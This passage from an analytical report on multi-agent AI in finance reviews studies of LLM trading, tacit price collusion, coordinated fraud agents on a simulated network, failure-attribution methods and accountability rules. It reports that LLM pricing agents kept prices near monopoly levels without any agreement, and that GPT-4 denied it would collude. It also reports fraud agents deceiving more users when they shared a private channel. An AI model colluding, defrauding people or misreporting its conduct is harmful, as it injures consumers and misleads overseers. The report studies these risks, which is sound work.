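*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested LLMs in a type of experimental market where human participants have often produced bubbles and crashes. The models mostly traded near the asset's fundamental value, in both single-model and mixed-model markets. But their final portfolios were more alike than people's, which suggests they used a narrower range of strategies. That may be harmless while the shared strategy is sound, but if it isn't, fewer traders are available to take the other side.

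More recent work is less reassuring. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes that markets with model traders can behave in many different ways, and that it is hard to predict whether a bubble will form. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) finds that models show many of the behavioural patterns of human investors but act more directly on their stated expectations. People who expect prices to fall sometimes hesitate to sell. If agents don't hesitate, a shared change of view could affect prices faster.

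### Collusion without an agreement

Herding agents can all lose money, whereas colluding agents keep prices high or divide up victims at the expense of people outside the group. Research on pricing algorithms uses "collusion" broadly, for prices that stay above the competitive level even though no human planned it.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents set prices for two competing sellers over 300 rounds. Each agent knew its own costs, sales and profits and both sellers' past prices. It could write plans for its next round but could not send messages to its competitor. The instructions asked for the highest long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The table shows averages per seller over the last 50 rounds:

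| Setting | Trials | Price | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competitive level | n/a | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, reminded that lower prices sell more | 21 | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, same reminder, told to prefer earlier profits | 12 | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, reminded only to protect profit | 21 | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Level a monopolist would choose | n/a | 1.92 | 33.8 |

Prices stayed well above the competitive level in every setting. With the reminder to protect profit, GPT-4 charged even more and earned close to the monopoly profit. GPT-5.2, tested in February 2026 with the same reminder, earned less, but its prices were still about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Telling agents to value earlier profits more had almost no effect, although it should make a rational seller more willing to cut prices.

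Fish and colleagues then looked for the reason in the agents' written plans. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such plans affect prices, they returned trials to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the trials continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that plans to avoid price wars raise prices, but they are probably not the main cause, since only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war. Agents also tended to answer a competitor's price cut with several rounds of lower prices, which makes undercutting less attractive.

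One firm can't bring prices down to the competitive level by changing only its own prompt. When an agent with the reminder about lower prices faced one told to protect profit, it charged less and earned more than its competitor, but both prices stayed above the competitive level. Switching to another developer's model may not help either, since Fish and colleagues report that a follow-up study found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

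These agents sold an unnamed product, not loans or securities. An auction experiment by Fish and colleagues is closer to finance, because dealers bid for bonds in a similar way. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both. When their prompts included a reminder that lower bids mean higher profits, each agent earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value, leaving the seller about 77%. Each earned only 0.6% when the reminder was instead that higher bids win more often. Fish and colleagues also cite work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which simpler trading algorithms learned to sustain profits above the competitive level.

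To rule out collusion, a firm's compliance officer needs to see the prices the model sets against a competitor. Asking the model about collusion is not enough. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, the answer was that it wouldn't.

### Fraud by groups of agents

In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) placed 10 fraud agents among 100 agents playing ordinary users on a simulated social network. Unlike pricing agents, which drift into collusion while doing a legitimate job, the fraud agents were instructed from the start to trick as many users as possible into sending money. They could post, comment and hold private conversations, and decide for themselves whether to work together.

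With DeepSeek-R1, the fraud agents deceived 41% of users when they had a private channel for sharing information and planning, and 17% when they did not. The channel also raised the share of private conversations that ended in fraud from 35% to 60%. The experiment measured what coordination adds to an existing fraud, not whether agents start defrauding people on their own.

The victims' models also affected how often they were deceived. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, deceived 11% of users running on a mid-sized Qwen model, 4% of those on a larger one and 1% of those on DeepSeek-V3 itself. DeepSeek-R1's success rate rose from 11% when conversations could last five rounds to 60% when they could last 40. A bank whose agent handles payment requests could therefore limit how long an unknown agent can talk to it.

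Ren and colleagues tried three defences against DeepSeek-V3, which deceived 15% of users without them. Warning labels lowered this to 10%, a monitoring agent that banned suspicious accounts lowered it to 3%, and having all users warn each other lowered it to 2%. The monitor caught about three-quarters of the fraud agents without banning an innocent user. The effect of the labels may be chance, because DeepSeek-V3's result without defences varies from 11% to 18% across the study's experiments. Ren and colleagues also conclude that fraud agents adapt to warnings, because successful conversations rose from 45.8% to 50.0%. It is too early to conclude this, because the rise may also be chance. The sample may be small, since 11 frauds in 24 conversations would give 45.8%.

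### Tests a firm can do itself

A firm can adapt these experiments to its own agent with a simulated market and some extra model calls:

| Risk | Test | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run | Put 15 copies in a simulated bank, then replace some with other models | The bank fails, though one copy acting alone does no harm |
| Herding | Give 100 copies the same news separately, then repeat with falling prices | Nearly all of them sell at once |
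| Collusion | Let the agent set prices against a copy, then against a seller that undercuts it | Prices settle above the known competitive level |
| Fraud | Let several agents approach it with a consistent false story | It pays more often as the conversation gets longer |

Each test needs several versions of the prompt, because small changes in wording had large effects on pricing and herding. It also needs more than five trials, since a bank that fails in all five could still have a survival rate as high as 43%.

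A test with fifteen copies of an agent is fair if most depositors use the same model, but exaggerated if hardly any do. A firm can't find out how many other firms use a similar agent. Only a supervisor, or perhaps a large model vendor, can collect that information.

### What central banks and the Financial Stability Board say

Official bodies have mostly issued warnings so far. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave a speech in February 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*, on two hypothetical futures for the technology. *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (Treasury & Risk, 2025) reports his warning that generative AI could lead to herding and concentrate risk, which might amplify market swings. Business Quarter reported that the Bank of England similarly warned of greater volatility.

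*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) summarises a 2024 assessment by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, along with work by the OECD and a 2025 paper from the Bank for International Settlements. All three expect AI to improve efficiency and monitoring, but warn that it could worsen existing weaknesses if firms depend on the same outside suppliers, if their models behave alike, or if automated decisions spread too quickly for people to step in.

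The experiments by Hansen and Lee are the closest thing to an official test, though they reflect the two economists' views, not the Federal Reserve's. At a conference in Dallas in November 2025, they presented the experiments to balance earlier work, which had emphasised ways that AI could make trading more correlated. Discussing *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* at the same conference, Haoyang Liu noted that theory doesn't settle whether AI would herd more or less than people, or whether more herding would make markets less stable. This uncertainty is a good reason to run tests before writing rules.

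Rajan and Ruaño propose that supervisors' stress tests consider banks' cash reserves, their uninsured deposits and how closely their depositors are connected, measured for example by shared online audiences. This looks practical, since supervisors already test banks against hypothetical crises. The results for First Republic suggest testing several channels together.

*Dissecting AI Trading* suggests that regulators could require "cognitive guardrails", which are instructions in agents' prompts meant to keep markets stable. These may not work, since an instruction that should have lowered prices in the pricing experiments had no effect. A required instruction would also make all the agents in the market more alike. If it told agents to reduce their positions when volatility rises, each fund would be safer on its own, but they might all sell on the same day.

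## Tracing a loss to an agent and a step

Tests and limits make a loss less likely, but once one happens, the firm has only its records to work from. Those records have to show which agent and step caused the loss (causal attribution) and on whose authority the agent acted (principal attribution). Even with good records, the best automated methods identify the wrong step about half the time on the most widely used benchmark, and experts often disagree about which step caused the failure.

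### What to record

The mistaken payment could have started with the reader agent dropping the currency or with the supplier leaving it off the invoice. Even a complete log of what the invoice team's agents wrote would not show which happened, because it would not include the invoice that the reader agent received.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 184 failures from Who&When, an earlier collection whose logs contain only the agents' outputs. They concluded that a developer could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of them. They then built TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed traces that also include each agent's inputs, its tool calls and a description of the system. A model that searched the full traces identified the correct step 30% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 19% without the inputs, and to 17% without the inputs or the system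 description.

For the invoice team, a useful record of the final step would look like this:

| What to record | Entry for the mistaken payment |
| --- | --- |
| Input | The record for 48,000 euros, with the checking agent's pass |
| Output and tool call | An instruction to the bank to transfer 48,000 euros |
| Agent | Paying agent, instance 3, with its model and prompt versions |
| Principal and chain | The payables manager, then each agent that handled the invoice |
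| Authority and limits | Mandate to pay approved invoices; daily limit checked; currency not checked |
| Effect | The bank's own confirmation, with amount, time and payment reference |

The entries for chain, authority and limits follow *SARC* (2026), a framework for building governance into an agent system's architecture. *SARC* also distinguishes the agent that chose an action from the agent that carried it out. If a log records only "the agent decided to pay", nobody can tell afterwards whether a person had delegated that decision.

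Each running copy of an agent needs its own ID in the log. If four copies of the paying agent work in parallel and all are logged as "paying agent", a reviewer cannot tell which one had an old bank account in its memory. The log should also include the bank's confirmation, because a tool call shows that an agent requested a transfer but not that the money moved.

Chen, Wang and colleagues captured their traces with a software layer that copies every model request and response, so a firm can collect most of these records without rewriting its agents. It can then check the records before it needs them. Reid and colleagues recommend sampling completed tasks, asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened, and measuring the reviewers' accuracy and speed.

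### When nobody can say whom the agent acted for

A firm may know which agent failed but be unable to connect it to a person. Suppose the paying agent logs in to the bank through an account that two clerks and a payroll agent also use. The bank's records show only that this account sent the money.

Agents that serve several principals cause a similar problem. A treasury agent might move cash for five subsidiaries, and if the log doesn't record the principal for each task, nobody can establish which subsidiary asked for a transfer. Reid and colleagues also describe firms whose agents have identities that can't be traced to an accountable person. This can happen if the employee who set up the agent leaves and nobody takes it over.

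Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own entry in the firm's existing access system, with its own permissions and a named owner, instead of a shared or borrowed login. The owner answers for how the agent is set up, but someone else may have requested a particular payment, so the log should record both names. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a further safeguard, in which a separate service holds the bank key, checks that the agent's permission covers the payment, and makes the payment itself. That service is a natural place to log the principal, the agent and the permission together.

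Delegation can still break the chain linking an action to the agent that started it. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses an outside service to obtain sensitive data. The log records B's request but not that A started the task. *Auditable Agents* proposes measuring the share of actions for which the full chain can be recovered. If the invoice team can do this for 3,900 of its 4,000 daily payments, it scores 97.5%. That score would be misleading if the other 100 are the ones that took an unusual route because something had failed.

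Reid and colleagues consider the technology for closing these gaps mature, but they are writing about agents inside one organisation. The technology is much less developed for agents working across organisations. *AI Identity* (2026) found no protocol that could prove cryptographically which person had authorised a specific action at the third or fourth hand-over of authority. A purchase reaches the third hand-over when a customer authorises an assistant, which engages a shopping agent, which engages a payment agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for verifiable agent identifiers, and for limited-scope credentials that expire and that the agent cannot pass on.

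### Why the cause can stay hidden

Reid and colleagues describe three ways causal attribution can fail. The record may be incomplete, for example because the firm kept the reader's output but deleted the invoice. The record may be complete, but the decisive step may be hard to find, especially in a long trace with several mistakes. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm arose from many actions that were each reasonable.

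Reid and colleagues treat missing records and the difficulty of finding the decisive step as problems that better record-keeping can solve. This seems optimistic for finding the step, which also depends on how "decisive" is defined.

### Two definitions, two culprits

Much of the later research uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Let *Z* be 1 if a task fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent *i* made at step *t* of a trace τ, replace it with a correct action, and call the resulting trace τ(*i*, *t*). The mistake is a decisive error if

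*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ(*i*, *t*)) = 0

In words, the task failed, but it would have succeeded without this mistake. If a trace contains several decisive errors, Zhang, Yin and colleagues hold the earliest one responsible. Applied to the invoice, the definition gives:

| Step | Agent | Correct action | Would it have prevented the overpayment? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reader | Record the amount in kroner | Yes |
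| 2 | Matching agent | Ask for the currency | Yes |
| 3 | Checking agent | Compare the record with the invoice and reject it | Yes |
| 4 | Paying agent | None, since the record had a valid pass | n/a |

There are three decisive errors, and the reader made the earliest.

Chen, Wang and colleagues instead look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, and consider a mistake recoverable as long as a later agent has the job of catching it. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier misses it two steps later, the verifier is responsible. By this rule, the checking agent is responsible in the invoice case.

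Both rules are reasonable, but the rule of Chen, Wang and colleagues has an odd consequence. The reader would be responsible for the same mistake if the firm had never added a checking agent. If different vendors supplied the two agents, each will prefer the rule that blames the other's agent. To prevent the next loss, the firm should fix both agents whichever rule it uses.

The earliest-error definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues also has a technical weakness, because it lets every action after the corrected step become correct too. Suppose the reader agent misspelled the supplier's street and, a step later, dropped the currency. If someone corrects the street and every later action is also correct, the team pays the right amount. Read literally, the definition then makes the harmless misspelling the decisive error. A stricter test would change only one action and let the agents continue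 as they normally do.

### How often experts agree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether failures have a single correct attribution. Three experts independently read 289 logs of failed tasks and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and just one marked 56.1%. Some disagreements came from different ideas of how the agents should have worked. For example, one expert might expect them to search the web first, while another would accept them writing code first.

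The experts had no rule for choosing between plausible steps, which probably increased their disagreement. TraceElephant's annotators had one, and their independent labels reached 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like Cohen's kappa. The logs and measures differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that setting a rule beforehand helps annotators agree.

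Attribution can therefore be partly objective. A firm can test whether restoring the currency would have prevented the overpayment, but it needs a convention to decide which of three such corrections identifies *the* cause. It should choose that convention before a loss, when nobody yet knows whom it will favour, and ask any vendor whose tool "finds the responsible agent" which rule the tool applies.

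### From 14% to 53% on the exact step

Who&When, a benchmark by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, was the starting point for automated attribution in 2025. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer real-world questions, mostly by searching the web and reading files. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then had language models look for the decisive error by reading the whole trace at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly splitting it in two and choosing the half they judged to contain the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

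Newer methods do much better by giving the model less to read or more structure to follow. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DuoTrace, which learns what successful traces look like, then passes only the most unusual fifth of a failed trace, with the neighbouring steps, to another attribution method. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used which earlier results and follows suspicious steps forward to see what they affected.

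In one case, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. It retrieved the right table at step 12, overlooked a film in it at step 16, and gave the wrong count at step 19. DeFA correctly traced the error to step 16.

| Benchmark | Method | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When | Best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Whole trace at once, with GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
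| Who&When | DuoTrace with the method CORRECT | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| Who&When | DeFA, with GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant | Search of the full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | The same, with replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro, text sample | Whole trace at once, with GLM-5.2 | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Who&When Pro, text sample | DeFA, with GLM-5.2 | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Scores on Who&When Pro are much higher, but most of the difference comes from the benchmark. *ReCast* (2026) reports that each of the benchmark's 12,326 failures was made by putting one controlled error into a successful trace and keeping the result only if the task then failed. By reading the whole trace, the same model finds the faulty step in 69.7% of these failures but only 17.9% of those in Who&When, which arose naturally. A firm's losses are more likely to resemble the natural failures, and they may have several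 causes.

The newer methods also have less of an advantage if a near miss is good enough. With GLM-5.2, DeFA came within three steps of the labelled error 71.7% of the time, compared with 68.5% for reading the whole trace at once. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading the whole trace at once did better, at 72.8% to DeFA's 69.0%. DeFA therefore adds little for someone willing to read the suggested step and the three on either side of it.

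The agent scores are less impressive than they look because the teams are small. In 121 of the Who&When cases, the team has two to four agents, and a random guess would name the right one about 36% of the time. All the scores also depend on the labels, and if a fifth of the failures cannot be attributed reliably from their logs, some answers marked wrong may be as good as the official ones.

### Asking the agents to vote

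A twelve-agent team can produce more text than a single judge handles well. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) tests letting the agents investigate their own failure. Each agent writes a report on its own behaviour and anything suspicious it noticed in the others, then votes privately on which component failed, and software counts the votes. In the full version, the agents also read each other's reports and question each other before voting.

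The study includes a new benchmark, BLAME, and half of it uses TradingAgents, the simulated trading firm described earlier. In each trial, one of the twelve agents misbehaves in one of six ways:

- The market analyst describes a rising share as a falling one.
- The fundamentals analyst invents revenues and earnings.
- The news analyst invents a corporate scandal.
- The bull researcher undermines the case for buying that it is supposed to make.
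- The safe analyst argues for the largest possible position.
- The risk manager overrides advice to reduce risk and doesn't mention it.

With 17 trials of each fault, there were 102 trials per model. The vote could name any of 15 components, because the shared memory, the workflow and the data feeds could also be at fault. The table shows how often each method named the right one:

| Method | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B |
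| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single judge | 53.9% | 33.3% | 40.2% |
| Private vote, no reports | 83.3% | 66.7% | 37.3% |
| Private vote after writing own report | 85.3% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Vote after reading all reports | 36.3% | 34.3% | 53.9% |
| Vote after reading and questioning | 66.7% | 48.0% | 50.0% |

Reading the other agents' reports lowered accuracy in identifying the culprit by up to 49 percentage points. This happened because of a harmless oddity in the data feed, which delivered financial results dated after the simulated day. Most agents mentioned it in their reports, and it made the fundamentals analyst look suspicious. After reading the reports, many agents still voted for the real culprit but also voted for the fundamentals analyst. If eight of the twelve agents name the culprit and ten name the analyst, the analyst gets the most votes even though most agents correctly named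 the culprit.

With DeepSeek and GPT-OSS 120B, sharing the reports changed the verdict from right to wrong in about half of all trials and from wrong to right in none. A blind vote is meant to prevent this false consensus. With DeepSeek, the single judge also blamed the fundamentals analyst in 42 of the 85 trials in which another component was at fault.

The private vote's advantage over the judge is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Each trial had exactly one fault, and the vote count used this by naming only the component with the highest score. The judge's answer counted as wrong if it named an innocent component along with the culprit. After a real loss, nobody knows how many faults there were. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also chose the version without sharing after seeing these results, so it needs a test on new cases.

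BLAME tests only whether a single misbehaving agent can be found, so it doesn't cover bad hand-offs in which each agent acts understandably. Almost every method failed on the subtlest fault, and the full version of BLAME identified the bull researcher in only 3 of 51 trials. On 121 Who&When cases, private voting with DeepSeek found the right agent 55.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% for a single judge. DeFA scored higher, but on the full set and with other models.

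For a large team, private votes are still worth trying. With DeepSeek, they used about 583,000 tokens per trial, 14 times as many as the judge, but at an assumed price of one euro per million tokens, a trial would cost less than 60 cents. The full version cost nearly six times as much as the private vote and did worse.

### Testing an explanation by replay

Neither a judge nor a vote can establish what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who blames something earlier in a trace should test the claim by restoring the system to that moment, changing only the suspected cause, and letting the agents continue.

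For the invoice, the firm could restore the agents to their state just after the reader finished, then run them 20 times with the original record and 20 times with the currency added, using a simulated bank. If the team overpays in 18 of the original replays and in one of the corrected ones, the missing currency was very probably a cause. The firm also has to correct any copies of the error outside the reader's record, because if the matching agent has already saved "euros" in the supplier file, adding the currency to the record may change nothing.

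Restoring a system's exact state can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a test system in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with each other but differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail, so every copy repeated the same wrong sequence. Saving that position removed the differences.

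A firm should therefore replay an unedited trace first and check that it matches the original step by step. Checking only the final result isn't enough, since it was the same in all 24 states in this test. With a rented model, exact replay may be impossible. If so, the firm has to compare how often each version fails.

Replay has helped only a little so far. On TraceElephant, it raised the share of failures traced to the correct step from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more of the 220.

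### Dividing a loss between decisions and infrastructure

Methods that consider only agents' actions will always find an agent to blame, even if a lost message from the bank caused the loss. Sharma's *CausalLoss-Fin* avoids this by replaying simulated payments with individual messages repaired as well as with different decisions. It uses the merchant from FinalityBench and splits each loss into three parts:

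- Infrastructure: the program's actual loss, minus what it would have lost with every message repaired.
- Decisions: what it would have lost with every message repaired, minus what the best available program would have lost in the same conditions.
- Remainder: what the best available program would still have lost.

In one case, a customer pays $24.99 for an order. The payment settles, but the message telling the payment processor gets lost. The merchant's program keeps checking the processor, finds no payment and finally refers the case to a person. The merchant ends up $28.00 worse off than if its program had been given the outcome in advance.

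With every message repaired, the merchant's program and the best program both lose nothing. The infrastructure part is therefore 28 − 0 = $28.00, and the other two parts are zero. A method that can examine only the program's decisions would attribute the whole $28.00 to the program's failure to ship the goods at the start, when the program had no evidence of payment.

Of the seven messages that went wrong in this case, only the lost one and one that reached the bank's records out of order contributed to the loss. Repairing either removes the whole $28.00 loss, so scoring each repair separately would give a total of $56.00, twice the actual loss. Sharma instead uses the Shapley value, which averages what each repair saves over every possible order of repairs. Whichever of these two repairs comes first saves $28.00 and the other saves nothing, so each fault accounts for $14.00.

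Sharma describes the three-way split as exact. Its parts always add up to the loss, but so would the parts of a different split. The best program queries an authoritative source that the faults don't affect, so it would have lost nothing on this order even with all seven faults present. If the calculation replaces the program before it repairs the messages, decisions account for $28.00 (28 − 0) and infrastructure for nothing. The merchant's software vendor would prefer Sharma's sequence, and the payment processor would prefer the reverse. A contract that relies on such a split should specify the sequence or average the results of both.

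The choice matters less for repairs. Sharma's most efficient reliable method looks for the smallest set of messages whose repair removes the loss. It needed an average of 2.3 replays per case, compared with 280.1 for the full Shapley calculation. These tests used fixed programs, so one replay was enough to show the effect of a repair. With a language model, the firm would have to run each replay many times.

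### Harm with no decisive step

Sometimes no single correction would have prevented the loss. Suppose all ten depositors in the earlier example withdraw at once and the bank loses 2.4 units by selling its assets early. If any one of them had stayed, the other nine would still have emptied the bank. No single withdrawal is therefore a decisive error as Zhang, Yin and colleagues define it, although the withdrawals together caused the whole loss.

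The Shapley value can also divide this kind of harm. The ten depositors are identical, so each is responsible for 0.24 units. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) applied the method to extreme events in simulated economies, markets and social networks. They replaced different combinations of actions with safer ones, simulated the consequences, and calculated how much each action had contributed to the event. Even four agents acting five times each produce more than a million combinations, but a sample of 1,000 usually came very close to the exact result.

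In the simulated market, most of the risk built up shortly before the extreme event, while in the simulated economy it usually built up much earlier. A small group of agents contributed most of the risk in both simulations. A supervisor could use these results to decide which kinds of behaviour to restrict.

They are less useful for deciding how much each party should pay for a real loss. The shares depend on what the experts choose as the "safe" alternative to each action, and after a real bank run nobody can rerun the event to see how the other depositors would have acted. For harm of this kind, Reid and colleagues recommend assigning responsibility in advance, for example to whoever owns the system, approved it or was in charge of a control.

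### Debugging, compensation and discipline

Current methods are good enough to help with debugging. A wrong suggestion wastes some of an engineer's time, but the engineer can test it by replay before changing anything. The firm should ask for several candidate steps instead of one, since more than one agent often needs fixing. It should also keep the test cases from each loss to check whether the repair worked.

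Methods for tracing a loss to an agent are not accurate enough to decide compensation. If a firm charged vendors for their agents' losses using a method that identifies the right agent 72.3% of the time, it would charge the wrong vendor in about 28 of every 100 cases. At 41,570 euros per loss, those wrong claims would total almost 1.2 million euros. The firm could still use the method to find evidence, then rely on complete records, repeated replays and a rule the vendors agreed to in advance.

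These methods don't provide enough evidence to discipline anyone. They identify an agent, but a firm can only discipline people, and tracing a loss to the reader agent doesn't show that any person behaved badly. The manager who approved the hand-off may have known that it had no currency field, or may have relied on a test report that omitted this. To find out, the firm needs its approval records and the test results the manager saw.

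## Settling who answers inside a regulated firm

A trace may show that the reading agent dropped the currency, but a person or a firm still has to explain the loss, repair the system and bear the cost. A regulated firm already answers to its regulator for whatever its agents do, and in some countries a named manager may too. It is much less clear what that manager should have done about a team of agents, because regulators have said little about agents that work together.

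### The argument that nobody is answerable

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it can be unfair to hold people responsible for machines that learn, because their makers and operators can no longer predict what the machines will do. A team of agents seems to make the problem worse by spreading one decision over several steps. The argument then goes like this:

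1. It is fair to hold a person answerable for a harm only if they chose it, could have foreseen it or could have stopped it in time.
2. Nobody chose the harmful act.
3. Nobody could have foreseen it.
4. Nobody could have stopped it in time.
5. So it is not fair to hold anyone answerable.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. In the invoice case, only the second is true. Nobody chose to pay 48,000 euros, but somebody did choose to let agents pay invoices through a hand-off with no currency field.

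The third premise is false because foreseeing the kind of harm is enough. Foreign invoices are routine, and a colleague who received only the number 48,000 would have asked for the currency, even though nobody could have predicted that this invoice would go wrong on this day. The premise is more plausible when a harm appears only through an unfamiliar interaction between agents. Even then, the excuse works only once, because a firm that makes the same overpayment again can't call it unforeseeable.

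Even if four agents finish a payment in seconds, which makes the fourth premise look strong, people could have acted earlier by limiting payments to this supplier to 15,000 euros or holding transfers until the afternoon. A firm that chooses to build a system too fast for anyone to stop has made the premise true itself, and it would be strange if that excused the firm.

The first premise is also doubtful, at least for firms. An employer generally has to pay for the mistakes its employees make at work, even if it hired them carefully and supervised them well. The usual reasons are that the employer profits from the work, can absorb the loss better than the victim, and has the power to change how the work is done. These reasons also apply when a firm uses agents. The main reply to the argument is therefore that the firm and its managers stay responsible for the work whatever tool they use, even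 if no one can tell which agent erred.

The reply is weaker for individual managers. If a manager tested the hand-offs, set sensible limits and suffered a loss anyway, any punishment would be for bad luck. Under rules on personal liability, the outcome therefore tends to depend on whether the manager took reasonable steps. The firm will sometimes have to pay even though no individual did anything wrong, as already happens with human staff.

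The argument is strongest when applied between firms. In a bank run, no single depositor could have prevented the failure, and each had a right to their money. Reid and colleagues warn of failures that no single organisation's controls can address, and they find that no existing actor is responsible for some risks.

### A missing rule, missing evidence and a blamed reviewer

In the bank run, no rule makes any depositor answer for the joint result. Only a new rule would help, such as a notice period for withdrawing large deposits. Better logs would not help, because everyone already knows who withdrew.

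There is a rule for the invoice loss, but the evidence needed to apply it may be missing. If the firm didn't keep the test report the manager saw before the launch, the regulator may be unable to show that the manager was careless, and the manager may be unable to show otherwise.

A firm can also blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people blame the human nearest to an automated system, even if that human had little control over it. In the invoice team, that would be a clerk who has two minutes per payment and sees "48,000 euros, check passed" on the screen. The clerk's name is on the approval, so the clerk is the easiest person to discipline.

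A firm can test whether a reviewer had real control by checking four conditions: the screen showed the invoice, the reviewer had time to read it, the reviewer could refuse without a penalty, and refusing would have stopped the payment. If any condition was not met, whoever designed or staffed the approval queue should answer for that failure. If all four were met and the reviewer approved the payment without opening the invoice, the reviewer should answer for that.

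Regulators have started to accept that human review has limits. Those limits shaped the human oversight recommendations that the Financial Stability Board released for consultation in June 2026, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

### Whom the rules name and what they require

The table summarises the main rules in Britain, the United States, Singapore and the European Union as of December 2026:

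| Rules | Who has to answer | Records required | Interacting agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK senior managers regime | The senior manager in charge of the activity | Each senior manager's responsibilities | No specific rule |
| US model-risk guidance for banks | No named individual | None that regulators can enforce | Excludes agentic AI |
| US broker rules (FINRA) | A qualified supervisor for each type of business | Supervisory procedures and business records | Comments on agents, no specific rule |
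| Singapore's AI guidelines | Board and senior management | The draft called for an inventory of all AI use | Cover agents, with more guidance under discussion |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The firm, which must assign people to oversee the system | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | No specific rule |
| EU operational-resilience rules | The management body | IT contracts and incidents | No specific rule |

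### Britain

Britain has no separate AI law for finance and relies on its Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that activity, but it must show that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. No senior manager is responsible for AI as such. In larger firms, the chief operations function usually covers technology and the chief risk function covers risk controls.

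The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies this regime to AI unchanged. The FCA's David Geale said that individuals in financial firms are "on the hook" for harm that AI causes to consumers, according to a report by Parliament's Treasury Committee, quoted by the compliance vendor Aveni. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the FCA, in its reply to the committee, again pointed to its 2024 *AI Update*, which explains how the regime and the FCA's Consumer Duty apply to AI.

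According to the law firm HFW, the Committee's report of 20 January 2026 concluded that firms get "little practical clarity" about how existing rules apply. The Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on what assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. The Committee cannot compel the FCA to publish it, so a firm that launches agents this winter should check whether the guidance has appeared.

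The guidance is important because of two problems. In *AI in financial services*, the law firm RPC points out that senior managers need evidence that they understood and controlled a system, which is hard to produce if nobody can explain the system's decisions. Another firm, HCR Law, asks whether a manager must understand a tool's more complex features or only its general premise.

A sensible standard for a team of agents would require the manager to understand the controls rather than the model. The manager of the invoice team should know which agent can send money, how much it can send in a day, what happens when a fact is missing, what the tests left out and who can revoke the keys. The manager doesn't need to know how a language model chooses its next word. This is a suggestion, and the FCA could set a higher or lower standard.

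The UK government is also reforming the regime. It says in its *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* that it wants to give firms more flexibility while "maintaining strong accountability standards". The reform is unlikely to remove the manager's duty to take reasonable steps.

### The United States

American banks have less guidance on agents than British banks. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from a wrong or misused model. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, explains in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

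The guidance covers only part of some multi-agent systems. It applies to complex quantitative methods, such as a statistical credit score, if they rest on statistical, economic or financial theory. Suppose an agent collects an applicant's income, passes it to a credit-scoring model and drafts a decision from the score. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent. If the agent enters a monthly income where the model expects a yearly one, even a properly validated model will produce a wrong score because of the agent's error.

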